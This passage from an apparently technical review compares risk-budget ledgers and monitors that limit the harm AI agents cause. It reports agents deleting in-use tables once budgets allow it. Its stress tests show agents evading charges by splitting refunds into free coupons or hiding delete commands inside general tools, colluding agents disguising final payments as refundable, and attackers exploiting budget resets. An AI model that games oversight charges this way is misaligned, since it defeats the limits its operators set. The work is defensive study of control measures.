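The charge for deleting a table was about 6,400. Once the budget covered that charge, more than half of the runs included a destructive action. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the average loss was far below 6,500. But the budget did not limit the chance of a deletion.

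A live test of 150 runs followed the same pattern. In all 30 runs with a budget of 500 under the standard rule, the runtime prevented the loss that occurred without it, because the harmful commands required far more than 500. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted an in-use table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. The right budget also varies a lot between tasks. Chen needed a budget of 289 for customer refunds and 6,457 for the database to release half of the agents' authority, measured by how consequential the actions are.

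Chen's stress tests show how an agent could find actions whose risk charge is too low. A $500 refund had a charge of 675, so a budget of 500 didn't cover it, but an agent could instead issue ten $50 coupons, each with a charge of zero. In another test, a command to delete a table had a charge of 1,000, but the same command inside a general database tool had a charge of only 230. Chen closed both gaps by adding up related payments before any of them runs and by reading the command inside the tool call, but an agent may find others.

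### Fifty agents with one limit

A company that runs many agents on the same system needs one risk budget for all of them, because the risks allowed by separate budgets add up, just as they do when each job gets a fresh budget.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company accepts a loss of at most $250,000 per trading day from orders it can't fully undo. Usually the agents buy at different times and stay within the company's loss limit. Then a supplier's price jumps, giving them all a reason to buy at once. Each agent proposes two or three orders on average during this burst, and every order passes its own check.

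The losses averaged 2.4 times the limit and exceeded it in all 300 simulated runs. With the limit fixed, the losses grew in proportion to the number of agents, reaching 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. No agent's check could prevent this, because none tracked the total.

The remedy is a shared ledger that reserves a charge for each order before the order goes out and refuses any order that would take the total over the limit. It has to check the balance and reserve the charge in a single operation, or two agents could spend the same remaining budget. With correct charges, the fleet's losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 48% of it. The ledger allowed all the routine orders before the burst but only 14% of those in the burst. A circuit breaker that halted the fleet after losses reached the limit let them reach 2.2 times the limit when the delay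 in observing losses was as long as the burst.

The ledger guarantees only that the charges stay within the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish this from a bound on actual losses, which depends on how much the ledger charges for each action. When they halved the charges, the fleet's losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and this rose to 77% when colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable.

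Even correct charges of this kind wouldn't bound the chance of failure on the server. The ledger charges the 95th percentile of an order's loss, which the loss exceeds at most 5% of the time. This can work for many separate purchases, because high and low losses average out. But if a command has a 4% chance of destroying the database, the 95th percentile of its loss is zero, so the ledger would charge nothing. After 20 such commands, the chance of losing the data is 56%. Chen's runtime avoids this problem because the permitted error shrinks as the number of actions grows.

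Correlated effects make the charges hard to set. The union bound holds however the risks are related, but each charge has to cover the risk given the history, and a shared trigger changes that risk for every agent at once. On an ordinary day in the simulation, an order loses 25% of its value on average and rarely more than 52%, so the charge is 52%. In one test, the burst also made orders harder to undo, and the average loss rose to 75%. Filling the ledger during such a burst would permit losses of 0.75/0.52, or 144% of the limit. The fleet exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger still showed it within budget.

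Higher charges during the burst solved the problem only if the monitor detected the burst almost immediately. With a detection delay of a tenth of the burst's length, the fleet still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs. With a delay of a fifth, the higher charges made no difference.

Language-model agents are likely to respond to the same trigger in the same way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them took the same kind of external action.

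The design would also return a charge if an agent cancels an action or successfully undoes it, though the simulations didn't test this. A refund for a cancelled action is safe if the action never ran. A refund after a successful reversal is compatible with a limit on money lost if the charge covered the largest possible loss, but not with a limit on the chance of failure, because the reversal might have failed. Regularly renewing the budget also helps a patient attacker, who got 72% of a planned campaign through when the ledger reset the budget in each of three periods.

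### A sound ledger for output error

The ledger in *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression* has a bound that holds at every moment, but the bound limits output error, not harm. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, and a server can compress them to save memory. For each piece of data, the monitor decides whether to compress it or fall back to keeping an exact copy.

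The earlier approach divides a total error probability δ among the decisions in advance. Decision k gets δ/(k(k + 1)), the same shrinking schedule as for a series of server jobs, so the thousandth decision gets about a millionth of the total. In a production system, this budget ran out on every long request. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) uses a similar schedule and shows that a valid limit can also be uninformative. With about 80% of the entries still compressed, its limit on the change in the model's attention at each step was 1.54, but that change can never exceed 1.

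The new ledger limits the accumulated error instead. Let Lₜ be the error from decision t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let μₜ be an upper limit on its expected value given the history. The monitor has to decide whether to compress before it sees the error. For any fixed λ > 0, the curve of e^{λx} between 0 and 1 lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so

$$E[e^{\lambda L_t}\mid H_{t-1}] \le 1+\mu_t(e^\lambda-1).$$

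Dividing e^{λLₜ} by the right-hand side gives a factor that averages at most 1. The product of these factors is a supermartingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Taking logarithms, we get

$$\sum_{s\le t} L_s \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\sum_{s\le t}\ln\bigl(1+\mu_s(e^\lambda-1)\bigr)}{\lambda}$$

at every moment at once, with probability at least 1 − α. The monitor compresses only while the right-hand side is within the budget. For example, with 1,000 decisions, an expected error of at most 0.001 each, α = 5% and λ = 1.5, the total error stays below about 4.3.

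The same inequality could limit the chance of failure on the server if L were 1 for a loss of data and 0 otherwise. The budget would then have to be below 1, because a single loss is too many. With α = 5% and the best choice of λ, the risks of all the commands could sum to only about 1.9%, whereas the charging rule allows 5%. Like Khosravi and Huo's limit on the share of bad answers, the ledger is better suited to small errors that a system can tolerate in moderation.

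In one live test run, the ledger stayed within its bound at all 352,333 decisions. This is limited evidence, because the test checked something that follows from how the ledger works: the charge for the data actually compressed never exceeded the charge approved beforehand for the whole batch. The decisions also came in long sequences within requests, so they are far from independent.

In a separate test with settings fixed in advance, the monitor kept exact copies 14% of the time, compared with 30% for the older schedule. The result depends heavily on the size of the budget. In an earlier trial with a smaller budget, the new ledger kept exact copies 33.9% of the time, slightly more than the old ledger's 31.5%. With a budget 2.5 times as large, the new ledger kept exact copies only 0.8% of the time.

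The live ledger counted error in the stored data. A computer-checked theorem links limits on this kind of error to changes in the model's next-word probabilities, but some of the constants it needs are still unknown. The average change also varied widely by text, from 0.000002 to 0.26 across 80 test texts.

Even a perfect limit on that change would do little to bound harm. A model with an exact memory can still propose deleting a database, and a small change in probabilities may turn a safe command into a dangerous one.

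### Predicting the total from old logs

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates the probability that a run causes any harm, which is the quantity that matters for the server job. The method predicts what would happen if a company changed the rules for an agent already in use, and it has no running budget.

The researchers start with logs from runs in which a second model scored every step but nothing was blocked. They use these logs to predict how much harm would occur with a gate that ends a run when a score exceeds a threshold. For runs that the gate would have ended, the method counts only the harm that had happened by that step. It counts all the harm in the other runs. In a test with agents that used a command line, the method predicted harm in 3.9% of runs, and the actual figure with a live gate was 3.0%. The difference was within the margin of 3 percentage points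 that the researchers had set beforehand, but that margin is as large as the actual harm rate.

Such a prediction is possible only if the logs record when the harm happened. With that information, 300 runs were enough to certify with 95% confidence that the gate would keep the harm rate at or below 6.4%. Without it, the certified limit was 15.9%, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the gate would have stopped a run before or after the harm.

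A gate that refuses a step and lets the agent try again is harder to assess, because the logs don't show what the agent would do after a refusal. For one such gate, the harm rate could be estimated from 7,200 logged runs only as somewhere between 10.0% and 45.1%. Zhao and colleagues then restarted the affected runs from copies of the system saved just before the refusal. They predicted a rate of 15.8%, and the live result was 16.5%. Assessing a stricter or looser limit on what the gate allows through would require restarting a different set of runs.

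A monitor that ends the run when its budget is gone is also a stopping gate, so a company could use old logs to estimate the total chance of failure under that monitor. The estimate would apply only to the agent in the logs, whereas the worst-case certificates of Baheri and Wei cover any agent that uses only allowed actions. It assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to the monitor in advance. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about a gate, it gave up more often than they had predicted from the logs. When they replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so they couldn't estimate its harm rate from the logs alone. An agent that can see its remaining budget would probably need new tests too.

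The table compares the five systems.

| System | What it counts | When it charges | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Danger scores | After each step | No limit on the chance of failure | Scores and samples reveal the danger |
| Chen | Possible extra loss from each action | Before the action | Total extra loss exceeds the budget with probability at most α | Charges are high enough for every action the agent picks, and free actions do no harm |
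| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Loss that remains after recovery, across all agents | Before the action | Total charges stay within the limit | For a limit on actual losses, correct prices even when a trigger affects many agents |
| *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression* | Error from compression | Before each compression | Total error in a request exceeds the budget with probability at most α | Limits on the expected error are correct given the history |
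| Zhao and colleagues | Share of runs with harm | No running budget | A 95% confidence limit on the harm rate under one fixed gate | Nothing else changes, and the agent doesn't react to the gate in advance |
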